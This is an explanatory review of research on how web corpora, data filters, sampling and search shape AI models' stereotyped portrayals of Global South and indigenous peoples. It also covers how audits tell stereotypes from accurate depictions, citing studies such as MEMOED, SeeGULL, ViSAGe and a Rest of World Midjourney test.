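Bunce attributes the disagreement to differences in attachment rather than knowledge. The experienced foreign correspondents knew how politicians had exploited ethnicity, but the Kenyans had to live with the consequences of the coverage. This evidence comes from interviews, so it explains how the disagreement arose but can't show how often the published stories differed.

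African journalists who write about other African countries are outsiders too. *African Media Portrayals of the 1994 Genocide Against the Tutsi* (Chambers and Wahutu, 2024) found that 96 articles from Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria framed the events in Rwanda mainly as civil war and ethnic conflict. Wahutu's research on Darfur found that African journalists relied more on sources from rich countries than on African ones, according to The Page 99 Test (2024), a blog where authors discuss a page of their books.

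### Members' incentives and outsiders' records

Members also have reasons to stereotype themselves. Local freelance reporters are usually paid by the story, and a Kenyan news agency reporter told Bunce that "we've still got to feed London". African outlets that reprint agency stories therefore get stories chosen largely for customers elsewhere.

Africa No Filter classed 81 per cent of the stories in its survey of African outlets as hard news, and 13 per cent as about political violence, unrest or armed conflict. That 13 per cent is not comparable with the two thirds found in American newspapers, so the two figures do not show that Africans write less about conflict. The African figure includes only stories devoted to the subject, while the American one includes any article with at least one relevant word.

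Tourism boards and local charities face similar pressures. A tourism board in Papua New Guinea has good reason to advertise painted dancers, because tourists want to see things they can't see at home. A Malawian charity appealing to British donors may find, as a British charity might, that pictures of hungry children raise the most money. Not all outsiders who make such images are Westerners. Mohamed Amin, a Kenyan, took the pictures of Ethiopia's 1984 famine that inspired Bob Geldof to start Live Aid, according to *Why Change The Way We Write About Africa* (2023).

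Sometimes outsiders' records are among the few that survive. Without them, Wikipedia's biography of the Mohave leader Irataba would have had even fewer sources. The Myaamia, a Native American people also known as the Miami, have revived their language partly from dictionaries that French missionaries compiled around 1700, long before its last fluent speakers died. Even indispensable records like these can reflect what the missionaries thought worth asking about.

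The best-documented distortions are an emphasis on conflict in a few leading American newspapers and a habit of generalising about Africa in the British and French press. Senegal, Chad, Madagascar and some other countries had no study of their own in Scott's review, so there was no analysis of American or British coverage of them to compare with local writing. The Kenyan evidence compares nationalities rather than communities. None of these studies compares a rural or indigenous community's writing about itself with outsiders' writing about it, and none of the news studies covers Papua New Guinea, India's Northeast or the Mohave.

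## How do descriptions on the web become a model's defaults?

A user who asks a model for a story set in a Malawian village rarely specifies the roofs, clothes or food, so the model supplies them. The details it supplies most often are its *defaults*. These depend on how people have described such villages online, which descriptions reach the training corpus, how often those descriptions repeat the same details, and how the software selects among possible outputs.

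### What crawlers collect

Most large text corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that software gathers. It doesn't include anything a community keeps only on paper or in private chats.

In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a region to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public corpora made from this archive. They used only web addresses, looking for clues such as a .mw ending for Malawi or a "/uk/" section, and found a region for 26 per cent of the documents. The labels don't show where authors live. A British charity's page at a Malawian address counts as Malawian, and a Malawian student's blog at a .com address may get no label at all.

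Some of the gaps are too large for labelling errors to explain. The two corpora contain 1.33 billion English documents linked to Britain, and 546 documents linked to Malawi in Chichewa, its most widely spoken language. For Middle Africa, the region from Chad to Angola, they contain 20.5 million English documents and 1.6 million in the countries' other main languages. English is an official language in just one of the region's nine countries, Cameroon, so many of the English pages presumably address foreigners. The figures for Oceania are harder to interpret, because Australia and New Zealand publish mostly in English.

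Most of a small language's documents may also come from one website. Al Ghussin and colleagues examined 5,954 language-region combinations and found that a single site supplied more than half of the documents in 34 per cent of them. In 83 combinations, all the documents came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm full of machine-translated pages, which introduce translation errors.

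### What filters remove

Developers often discard most of what a crawler collects. Some filters keep only pages in a chosen language. Others score pages for "quality", often by how closely they resemble text the developers consider good, such as Wikipedia articles or the pages Wikipedia cites.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on English pages from 10.3 million websites whose "About" pages describe their creators. The study inferred a country for 6.5 million of the sites. When the CLD2 language filter removed the 5 per cent of pages it scored lowest, pages linked to Eastern Asia were 2.4 times as likely to be removed as pages linked to Northern Europe.

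Language filters sometimes misclassify English text that contains many foreign names, and they tend to treat each page as having only one language. An English corpus may therefore exclude a Hangzhou tea shop's page that describes the shop in English and repeats the text in Chinese, but include a British tourist's account of the same shop.

Regional differences were much smaller for another common set of filters, the Gopher rules, which check things like length, repetition and symbols. They removed 31 per cent of pages linked to Eastern Asia and 26 per cent of those linked to Northern Europe. Lucy and colleagues also found no significant relationship between a country's filter scores and its GDP, so it would be wrong to say that filters simply remove pages from poor countries.

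A page's topic usually affected the quality filters' results more than its region did. One filter scores pages by how closely they resemble pages that Wikipedia cites, and developers used versions of it for the LLaMA model and the RedPajama corpus in 2023. When the researchers kept only the top tenth of pages by this score, they kept 28 per cent of the news and media pages. Removing only the bottom tenth cut 21 per cent of a group of blog-like pages. A corpus filtered this way would have a larger share of news and a smaller share of personal accounts of daily life, which could matter a good deal for countries that foreign newspapers cover mainly in times of conflict. Other filters favoured the same blogs, though, and nearly all of them favoured individuals' pages over organisations'.

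Newer filters may do less damage. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) translated web pages from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with existing English filters, and trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text. A language model with 8 billion parameters, trained further on text that this filter selected, scored 61.6 per cent on CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge. With a filter built directly from multilingual data, the score was 61.4 per cent. A version that had learned only from English pages scored 59.3 per cent.

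This is good but limited evidence that filtering text by an English notion of quality need not erase cultural knowledge. The test compared filters with each other, not with unfiltered text. The four countries with separate results were China, Japan, France and Brazil, none of which is poorly digitised. A model can also answer questions about a culture correctly and still describe its people in clichés.

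Filters for image corpora often use CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches its caption. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) that CLIP filtering disproportionately excluded culturally specific material, even when they started from 100 billion image-caption pairs. Their filtered set also kept only English captions, which may explain part of the loss.

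Without such filtering, a larger dataset helped. One model trained on 100 billion different pairs once each, and another of the same design trained on 10 billion pairs ten times each. On a test of guessing where photographs of household objects came from, the first scored 41.7 per cent and the second 35.9 per cent, while their scores on standard Western-centric tests barely differed. Rare scenes seem to occur often enough for a model to learn them only in an enormous corpus. But a model that recognises a Burundian stove in these tests won't necessarily draw one.

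### Which countries captions name

An image generator can connect a place with a picture only if the caption mentions the place. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) counted the countries in captions from three widely used image corpora, Re-LAION, DataComp and Conceptual Captions. They sampled up to a million English captions from each corpus for each of 20 common subjects, including houses, kitchens, cars, beaches and wedding dresses.

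To assign captions to countries, the researchers first used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract any place name. Software looked up the name in GeoNames, a database of places, and retrieved the closest matches with their countries. Gemini then chose a country using both the caption and the matches, since "Cambridge" could be in England or Massachusetts. A separate classifier discarded pictures that didn't show the subject, because a caption about a house may accompany a picture of the people in it. On 5,000 captions that the researchers had labelled by hand, 91 per cent of the countries assigned were correct, and the method found 93 per cent of the countries in the labels.

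The United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48.0 per cent of the English captions that named a place, African countries for 3.8 per cent and South American countries for 1.8 per cent. In Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4 per cent, so a developer who keeps only English captions discards much of the available material about the continent.

A country's share also had a correlation of 0.82 with its total GDP (1 would be a perfect match). In Re-LAION the correlation with GDP *per person* was only 0.22, which suggests that the size of an economy matters much more than how well off its people are. Large economies have more houses and cars to photograph, but this doesn't fully explain their larger shares, since nearly half of all countries had less than two thirds of the house pictures that real-world figures would predict.

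These numbers measure which places captions are about, not who wrote them. A British holiday company may have written "Beach house in Zanzibar", or the house's Zanzibari owner may have. Basu and colleagues did not try to separate the two, so the low African share shows that material is scarce, but not how much of it came from outsiders.

Between 55 and 58 per cent of the English captions named no place, and for kitchens the share was above 80 per cent. We can't tell from these captions where the kitchens are, but a travel writer in Fez has more reason to write "Moroccan kitchen" than a homeowner in Ohio has to write "American kitchen". If that habit is common, the plain word "kitchen" comes to mean the kitchens of the people who write the most captions, and "Moroccan" becomes attached to kitchens that a visitor found striking. Nobody has tested this on these corpora, but it would fit Urman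 and colleagues' finding that image systems' results for United States prompts stay closest to the default.

More pictures of a country don't always mean more variety. Norway appears more often than Mexico in Re-LAION, but its pictures are mostly of mountains, bridges and scenery. Mexico's cover a wider range of themes, but these include police and migrants, so the added variety isn't necessarily favourable.

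### How frequency becomes association

Researchers can sometimes trace a model's text output back to the training documents behind it. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) did this for OLMo-7B, a small language model from 2024 with a public training corpus. The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences about a neighbour from one of 110 cultures, such as "At dinner, she probably likes to eat", and collected 300 completions per culture for food and 300 for clothing. Their method, MEMOED, classes a link between an item and a culture as *memorised* if the two are unusually strongly associated in the corpus.

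MEMOED first looks for documents that could have taught the link. For each document that mentions both the culture and the item, it calculates a signal-to-noise ratio:

log₂ (mentions of the culture ÷ mentions of all other cultures)

In an invented example for biryani and India, a recipe page mentions India eight times and other cultures twice, so its ratio is log₂(8 ÷ 2) = 2. A page with a ratio of 0 or more counts if "India" and "biryani" are close enough for the model to have processed them together. A page with a ratio between −1 and 0, such as one that mentions India three times and other cultures four times (−0.4), counts only if the two words are within two sentences of each other. Pages below −1 don't count.

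The *contribution score* is the share of all documents mentioning the item that count towards the culture. If 10,000 documents mention biryani and 4,000 count towards India, India's score is 0.4. MEMOED then compares the scores of all the cultures for which the model suggested biryani. Suppose there were 19 others, each with a score of 0.02. India's z-score, the number of standard deviations its score is above the average of the 20, would be 4.4. The threshold for memorisation is 2.6, so biryani would pass easily. In the real data, biryani passed and roast turkey did not.

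An item that the model suggested for six or seven cultures could never pass the threshold, because none of six or seven numbers can be as much as 2.5 standard deviations above their average. (For five or fewer cultures, MEMOED uses a different rule.) The method therefore probably misses some memorised items, but the main correlations hardly changed when the researchers lowered the threshold to 2.

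Only 45 of the 110 cultures had any memorised clothing item, compared with 97 for food. Cultures that appeared in more documents generally had more memorised items, with rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Some memorised items weren't traditional, such as business suits for Japan.

When a culture is rare in the corpus, the model mostly produces generic items. It was trained on few sentences about what Salvadorans wear, for example, so its predictions stay close to what usually follows "is probably wearing". Items with no particular tie to any culture, such as jeans and shirts, made up 91 per cent of the clothing responses. Almost all of these items appeared in the corpus at least 1,000 times as often as the memorised items.

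A model sometimes fills gaps in what it knows about one culture with items from a better-documented one. The model had memorised the kimono for Japan but also suggested it for South Korea, Italy, Kenya and El Salvador. The more clothing documents a culture had, the more often the model suggested its memorised clothes for other cultures, with a correlation of 0.76. For food, the model also suggested more of other cultures' dishes for cultures with fewer documents.

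Li and colleagues think that items spread from one culture to another through documents that mention both. They examined four items in detail, including the hijab. In documents that mention the hijab, Iran and Saudi Arabia together, typical words include "government", "politics" and "rights", which suggests that the link came largely from news and political writing. But a borrowed item isn't always a mistake. MEMOED assigns the hijab to Iran because Iran stands out statistically, although many Saudi women wear one too.

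These results support a weaker claim than the one critics usually make. In this test, the model's failures on rare cultures were typically bland rather than exotic, and a bland description may be accurate, since a Zambian neighbour in an American suburb may well be wearing jeans. The method also doesn't account for who wrote each page, so it can't show whose descriptions the model learned from. Because the results are correlations, only experiments that change the training data can establish causation.

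### How sampling favours the majority

Even a model that had learned the corpus's proportions perfectly could exaggerate them. For each next word, a language model calculates a probability for every candidate, and a separate routine picks one. Many applications control this choice with a setting called *temperature*. The routine raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature makes the likelier candidates even more likely.

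Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of the descriptions of houses in some district mention mud walls and 20 per cent mention concrete. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so the routine squares the two shares, giving 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.2² = 0.04. The probability of mud walls is then 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94 per cent. The last column of the table gives the chance that a story with three independent details, each with the same 80/20 split, follows the majority on all three.

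| Temperature | Mud walls | Concrete walls | All three details follow the majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 80% | 20% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 88% | 12% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% | 83% |

If half of the real houses are concrete, web descriptions already overstate how common mud houses are, and sampling exaggerates this further. Many applications also drop the least likely candidates. If an application keeps only the most likely candidates that together reach 95 per cent, a portrayal with a 4 per cent share can disappear completely.

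How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Li and colleagues repeated their test at temperatures of 0.75 and 1.25, and the results overlapped with the originals by more than 90 per cent. This suggests that the skew comes mainly from the learned probabilities. However, the overlap measure they name usually compares only which items appear in two lists, not how often they appear, so each item's share of the results may still have changed.

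Image generators' output can also be much narrower than their training data, though they don't use temperature in this way. Basu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.3, a 2022 generator trained on an English LAION corpus, to make 250 pictures of each subject in each country. The pictures looked fairly realistic but covered almost none of the variety in the corpus. The real pictures were 2.7 times as diverse, by a measure of how many distinct images a collection effectively contains.

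Generated images of cars in India showed them as old and dilapidated, although the corpus showed Indian cars of many kinds. Images of American cars had much less of this problem. Comparing generated images with web photographs is a little unfair, because prompts as bare as "photo of a car in India" produced many close-ups, while web photographs show cars in all sorts of settings. Still, the Indian example shows that a model can produce a stereotype even when the corpus is more varied.

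### What web search adds

Many assistants now search the web before they answer, which could make up for gaps in training, depending on which pages they find. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared the news sources that three search engines and four language models used for 1,901 events in nine Latin American countries. The events date from April and May 2025, after the models' training data ended. One was a United Nations warning that indigenous groups in Colombia faced extinction.

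The researchers turned each headline into a question and submitted it as four kinds of user: a local asking from the country in its local language, a tourist asking from the country in English, a member of the diaspora asking from the United States in the local language, and a foreigner asking from the United States in English. They submitted 49,207 requests in total.

On average, 41.3 per cent of the news outlets that search engines returned to local users were domestic. The language models' shares were 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. The researchers measured diversity by the chance that an outlet picked at random from one answer matches an outlet picked at random from another. If the chance is 1 in 40, the system effectively draws on 40 outlets. The table shows this effective number of outlets for questions about the same country.

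| System | Effective outlets, local users | Effective outlets, foreigners | Domestic share for locals, compared with search engines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 16 | 12 | −3.6 points |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18 | 35 | −11.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29 | 33 | −9.2 points |
| Grok 3 | 42 | 45 | −9.5 points |
| Google | 24 | 80 | – |
| Yahoo | 45 | 83 | – |
| Bing | 54 | 87 | – |

The paper's title says that language models use less local and less diverse news than search engines. The claim about diversity is clearly true for people who ask in English about one country. For locals, it depends on which systems are compared, since Claude and Grok drew on more outlets than Google did. The models consistently used less domestic news only for locals. GPT-4o mini gave tourists and foreigners a larger share of domestic news than the search engines did.

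The four models were also old when the study appeared, and newer ones may search differently. The countries' own media also matter. Brazil and Argentina were the only countries where domestic outlets made up more than half of the news sources on average for every system.

Domestic outlets can be outsiders too, as a Lima newspaper is to a Quechua village. Some questions were also in a language that didn't suit local users. Those about Haiti were in French, although most Haitians speak mainly Haitian Creole.

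Web search can even reinforce a model's stereotypes. Kerche and colleagues describe an experiment by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2025), who gave Google's Gemini access to web search. Its answers to questions about cultures became slightly more accurate, but on tests for stereotyping, it chose the stereotyped answer more often than without search.

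## How can a stereotype be told from an accurate depiction?

Many features that critics call stereotypical are common in real life, so finding them in a model's output is not enough to show that the output is a stereotype. A depiction of a Malawian family outside a village house is hard to judge because most Malawians do live in villages, whereas a shopper in Port Moresby with face paint and no shirt is easy to recognise as a stereotype. Researchers mainly use four criteria: how common a feature is in real life, whether it appears on lists of known stereotypes, how much the model's outputs vary, and how people from the community judge them.

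### Real-world rates

Suppose an auditor asks an image generator for 40 pictures of daily life in a country, and 34 of them (85 per cent) show villages. Another 40 pictures would give a slightly different count, so the auditor calculates a 95 per cent interval, the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. Here the interval is about 71 to 93 per cent. The auditor then looks up the rural share of the population in the country's census.

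If the census figure is 80 per cent (an invented number, like the others in this example), it lies inside the interval, so the test gives no good evidence of exaggeration. It doesn't prove accuracy either, since the generator's true rate could be 90 per cent. With 340 villages in 400 pictures, the interval would narrow to between 81 and 88 per cent, just above the 80 per cent census figure. If the census figure is 60 per cent, even 40 pictures are strong evidence that the generator shows villages too often for this prompt. They wouldn't show why, or whether outsiders' captions are the cause.

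Even if the share of pictures showing villages matches the national figure, the villages themselves could look wrong. Every house could have a thatched roof in a country where most have iron ones. The national figure is also the wrong target for many prompts. When Kiden and colleagues had Ugandans rate pictures from Google's Gemini in 2025, the raters saw rural scenes even where the prompt named Kampala, the capital. Almost no pictures of Kampala should show villages, however rural Uganda is as a whole.

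There are no official figures for many features, such as what people wear to birthday parties. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) compares more than 16,000 generated images with 8,000 from Google Image Search. This comparison can show whether a generator exaggerates what is online, but the baseline includes the web's own distortions.

Where good data exist, they can show when a portrayal exaggerates a real difference. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) describes the "kernel-of-truth" idea from psychology, that some stereotypes exaggerate real differences. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models' simulated survey answers with real ones. Political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent in the models' answers. The political groups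 did differ, but a person's politics predicted their attitudes far less well than the models' answers implied.

### Lists of known stereotypes

Auditors can use a list of known stereotypes to decide which associations to look for. *SeeGULL* (Jha, Davani and colleagues, 2023) lists 7,750 stereotypes about people from 178 countries. Three language models drafted about 81,000 candidates, such as "Italian, gangsters", from pairs of known examples. For the most distinctive candidates, three raters living in the same part of the world said whether they had come across the stereotype, not whether they believed it. A candidate needed only one yes to be included, and all three raters said yes to only 1,171 entries, or 15 per cent.

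SeeGULL's 89 raters came from 16 countries, so most nationalities had no rater of their own. A Kenyan, for example, might have judged what people say about the Togolese. Stereotypes that rarely appear in English text were also unlikely to become candidates for the dataset.

For *AfriStereo*, Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025) asked 107 volunteers in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria to write down stereotypes they knew, and collected 1,163. Nigeria supplied 68 per cent of the volunteers. Most volunteers were urban, because the researchers recruited through social media and personal networks. Volunteers had to come from one of the three countries or live there, so foreign residents could take part. A stereotype such as "Yoruba people are loud" may also have come from a Nigerian who isn't Yoruba.

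Le Beux and colleagues then paired each stereotype with an opposite and checked which sentence a model gave a higher probability. A model with no bias towards either should give the stereotype the higher probability in about half the pairs. Nine of eleven open models from 2019 to 2024 did so significantly more often, in 63 to 78 per cent of pairs.

But half isn't a neutral mark, because "intelligent" may be a more likely word than "unintelligent" no matter who the sentence is about. The clearest results also concerned age and profession, with entries such as "doctors are intelligent", which have little to do with Africa in particular. Results for ethnic groups were less consistent. So far, AfriStereo is better evidence of what some people in these countries say about the Luo or the Serer than of what models have learned about them.

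For *ViSAGe*, Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) kept the 385 of SeeGULL's 1,994 attributes that a picture can show, such as "sombrero". Raters looked for these attributes, and for an equal number of randomly chosen ones as a control, in generated images of 135 nationalities. On average, the stereotypical attributes were three times as likely to appear as the random ones.

That result doesn't separate false depictions from true ones. "Dark" counted as a stereotype of Sudanese people, many of whom have dark skin. SeeGULL's coverage is also uneven, with 63 visual attributes for Australians but only one each for about 30 nationalities, including Omanis and Mongolians. Auditors using this list to test whether a generator draws all Mongolians alike would have only one attribute to check.

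### Variation across outputs

Measuring how much portrayals of a culture vary can reveal flattening that isn't on any list of known stereotypes. Auditors can count recurring details, as Urman and colleagues did with words, or use automatic image-similarity scores.

A few similar pictures aren't suspicious. If 80 per cent of a country's people live in villages and a generator matches that rate, four pictures will all show villages 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). Forty pictures would all show villages only about once in 7,500 tries. Variety doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a generator could draw forty different festivals that don't exist.

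The auditor also needs other countries for comparison, because models may produce too little variety for everyone. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites several studies in which models' simulated answers varied less than people's, and a comparison in which models imitating a group sounded more like outsiders' expectations of that group than like its members. Low variety is compatible with the exaggerated differences in political attitudes, since a model can understate the differences within groups while overstating those between them.

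### What members notice

Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, collected over 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The raters judged real and generated pictures of six everyday things, including bags, cars and shopfronts. Where residents and outsiders disagreed, outsiders often accepted rural scenes and rudimentary infrastructure as typical of Africa or Southeast Asia when residents did not. Residents more readily accepted things with no local markers, such as a plain bag. These differences come from examples where the two groups disagreed, and the overall pattern for generated images was more mixed, but they suggest that outside coders will sometimes accept a stereotype as accurate.

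Members of a culture can also spot errors that no statistic covers. For *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. One Indian participant objected to a picture of people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship. A Pakistani participant said that women go to the press club to protest, but the women in the picture looked dressed for a picnic. Boats and clothes like these do exist, so only someone who knows the place would see that they don't belong there.

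Community members who rate a portrayal may be judging how they want to appear rather than whether it is accurate. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) deliberately measures this preference. A designated lead for each of three disability communities rated generated images from 1 to 5, and a model learned from these ratings to score new images. The blind community in Kenya wanted to see blind students in education and careers, partly to counter the belief that schooling them is pointless. That preference is reasonable, but such images could overstate how many blind Kenyans have those opportunities.

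### When members disagree

Members of a community often disagree about the same picture. In the ratings that Kiden and colleagues collected, Swiss raters differed by region. Two French-speaking raters found a picture coherent, while the German-speaking rater gave it the lowest score because the lederhosen were Bavarian. Age seemed to matter in South Korea, where only the youngest rater objected to faces with double eyelids, which she associated with pressure to look a certain way. Irish raters living abroad minded how often pints of Guinness appeared more than those in Ireland did.

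Living abroad doesn't always make people more sensitive. In the Nigerian group, the only rater who objected to one portrait was the only one still living in Nigeria. She was also the only woman, so her objection can't be attributed to residence. Most groups had about three people, so any of these contrasts could reflect one person's taste.

SeeGULL offers a more systematic comparison. For each region outside North America, Jha and colleagues also asked three North American residents who identified with the region whether they recognised each stereotype. The table shows how many raters recognised each one.

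| Stereotype | Raters living in the region | Raters from the region in North America |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indians smell bad | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Colombians are poor | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Nepalese are mountaineers | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Japanese are greedy | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Iranians are cruel | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Members of a diaspora hear the stereotypes people hold where they now live, while residents of the home country hear those held in nearby countries. A panel drawn from only one of these groups would miss some stereotypes.

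Class is the least studied of these divisions. None of these rating studies compares rich and poor members of a community, and recruitment often leaves out the poor. *Jury Duty* (2026) recruited ten annotators aged 24 to 30 through university-affiliated groups, all of whom spent at least ten hours a week on their country's social media. Raters this similar may agree with each other because of what they have in common. Among Kiden and colleagues' groups, agreement was highest in Pakistan, where the raters were all women in the same age range.

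*CulturalFrames* (2025) reports cases where raters found different faults in the same image, so their comments together covered more problems than any one rater had seen. Averaging the scores would hide most of these differences, so reporting who objected and why makes more sense.

### Doesn't every depiction leave something out?

No single picture of Pakistan can include everyone who lives there. In Qadri and colleagues' Pakistani workshop, one participant defended pictures of women in traditional clothes, saying that an image generator should represent the culture and not "a small minority of women". Another replied that every picture showed the same culture, and that one in four could show a woman from a more modern setting.

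This reply depends on looking at the whole set of pictures rather than just one. Random omissions would differ from picture to picture. The omissions are systematic if the same things are repeatedly missing, especially if this happens more for some countries than for others. A Sri Lankan participant complained that the images never included post offices, railway stations or beaches, although Sri Lanka is an island. Averaging can't excuse the Kampala pictures either, because the user had asked for something more specific than the national average.

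Even when people know that omissions are systematic, they may disagree about what to add. Another Pakistani participant thought officials would want "whitewashed" images, but preferred to keep the stray cats and electricity poles. Removing every difference between countries would also be inaccurate. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that models should recognise real group differences in some situations. Its review of 37 papers on fairness tests found none that checked factual knowledge of such differences, for example which groups are underrepresented in which jobs.

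Whether a depiction is a stereotype depends largely on the occasion, and the same outfit can be accurate for one prompt but not for another. A participant in one of the Indian workshops would wear the clothes shown in a picture when in the village but not in the city. Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, warns that tests which reduce culture to fixed traits may themselves stereotype people, and proposes starting from "when is culture?" instead of "what is culture?".

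### Common faults in audits

Many audits use too few prompts. For its main part, ViSAGe used three short English prompts, such as "a photo of" a person of some nationality, and generated 15 images per nationality. With so few images, the ratio of stereotypical to random attributes could become extreme. Stereotypical attributes were 27 times as likely as random ones for Nigerians, and the ratio wasn't finite for the Togolese and the Danes because the raters found no random attributes at all. In the village example, the interval of 71 to 93 per cent covers only chance variation in the pictures, not the effect of rewording the prompt, so ten prompts with four pictures each would be more informative than one prompt with forty.

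ViSAGe also tested only one image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Jha and colleagues expected the results to hold for other generators but left testing them to later work. An English-only test may not predict what a Swahili speaker gets from a Swahili prompt.

Another weakness is that some coders come from outside the cultures they judge. The ViSAGe raters identified with various nationalities but all lived in the United States. In *SoS* (2026), three annotators chose which of five cultures an image showed, with options including Senegalese, Algerian and Afghan. They knew some of the five much better than others, and agreed with one another only moderately.

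Finally, naming a country in a prompt can imply that the image should include national markers. For "a birthday party in Ireland", Gemini drew leprechaun hats, shamrocks and flags, and an Irish rater thought it had interpreted the request as an Irish-themed party. Auditors can reduce this effect by implying the place through the language of the prompt, or at least use the same wording for every country and compare the results.

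Kiden and colleagues used the same wording for Switzerland and Uganda. The Swiss raters found stereotypes in every picture of Switzerland but called none of them demeaning, because they showed an idealised country that Switzerland promotes to tourists. The Ugandan raters called 60 per cent of their pictures demeaning. The wording may explain why both sets were full of national markers, but not why Uganda's were so much less flattering. Some of the gap may come from differences between the raters, though, because the Nigerian group called only 3 per cent of its pictures demeaning.

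## How do image generators depict people from the Global South and indigenous peoples?

A few raters can show that generated pictures of Uganda are less flattering than those of Switzerland, but larger sets of images are needed to measure how often a generator produces unflattering pictures, and of whom. Several of the larger audits focus on clothing because it is easy to see and should vary with what a person is doing.

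### Clothes that don't change with the activity

The image of a shirtless shopper from Papua New Guinea comes from an audit in which Ghosh and colleagues compared images of people from 13 Global South countries with images of people from the United States, Britain and Australia. They asked Stable Diffusion XL for people at home, at work, hiking, flying, cooking, buying groceries and playing sports. The main text reports 25 images per prompt, but the appendix describes 480 prompts run twice each. The researchers also made some images with DALL-E 3 for comparison, but scored only the Stable Diffusion ones.

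The score measures how much an activity changes the picture:

1. The researchers generated baseline pictures from a prompt with no activity, such as "person from Libya".
2. They generated pictures of people of the same nationality doing something, such as "person from Libya getting groceries".
3. CLIP, the model that developers also use to filter image corpora, turned each picture into a list of numbers. Similar pictures get similar lists.
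4. For each activity picture, they calculated its *cosine similarity* to the baseline, which is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and lower the more they differ.
5. They averaged the results for each activity and country.

Suppose CLIP described each picture with only two numbers, with (3, 4) for the baseline, (4, 3) for a grocery picture and (4, 0) for a golf picture. To compare two pictures, we multiply the matching numbers, add the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Against the baseline, the grocery picture scores (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 and the golf picture scores 12 / (5 × 4) = 0.6, so golf changed the picture more.

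Two pictures in the paper that differ only in background have a score of 0.91. Another two, which also differ in clothing, have a score of 0.37. Ghosh and colleagues therefore interpret a high score as a sign that people wear the same outfit whatever they are doing. The average score was 0.40 for the three rich countries and 0.74 for the 13 others. The table shows six of the 16 countries.

| Country | At home | On a flight | Playing sports | Average, all activities |
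| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Colombia | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Mexico | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Sudan | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Papua New Guinea | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The gap is large but varies by activity. Images of a Colombian on a flight scored about the same as images of an Australian on one. In all 13 Global South countries, the score was lower for sports than for being at home, presumably because tennis and football have their own clothes, which partly replace the national costume.

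A high score doesn't prove that the clothes are wrong, because Colombia would also score high if a generator dressed every Colombian in jeans for every activity. The evidence of exoticism comes from the pictures themselves, which showed Mexicans cooking in sombreros and Egyptians wearing the striped headcloth of the pharaohs on a plane. Sudanese people appeared in white robes and turbans throughout, which is a less obvious error because many Sudanese do dress this way.

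The score also covers the whole picture, including faces, lighting and setting. Ghosh and colleagues looked for misleading scores, but their example is of similar outfits in different colours that score too low. A score that is too high because of something other than clothing would matter more for their conclusion.

### A hundred pictures of one person

In 2023, for *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes*, the news site Rest of World asked the image generator Midjourney for a person, a woman, a house, a street and a plate of food from China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and the United States. The prompts contained little detail beyond the subject and country, and Rest of World generated 100 images for each combination.

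Of the 100 pictures of "an Indian person", 99 seemed to show a man, almost always over 60, and 92 showed a turban or similar headwear. Sombreros or similar hats appeared in 99 of the 100 pictures of Mexicans. Most pictures of Nigerian houses showed peeling paint or broken materials. Few pictures of Nigerian women showed anything like a hijab, although about half of Nigerians are Muslim.

The American pictures were uniform too. All 100 people appeared with a flag, 94 of them were women, and 84 of the 100 plates of American food had a flag on them. Such bare prompts encourage national emblems, as "a birthday party in Ireland" did, so this test probably exaggerates how often emblems appear when users write more detailed prompts. But a woman next to a flag could still be a student or an accountant, while an old man with a turban, prayer beads and a mark on his forehead looks like a holy man.

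In ViSAGe, Jha and colleagues tested whether users of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from 2022, could avoid a stereotype by asking for something else. For each of 135 nationalities, they generated default pictures, pictures with a stereotypical attribute ("a poor Bangladeshi person") and pictures with a non-stereotypical one ("a rich Bangladeshi person"). They then used CLIP to measure whether the default pictures were more similar to the stereotypical or the non-stereotypical set.

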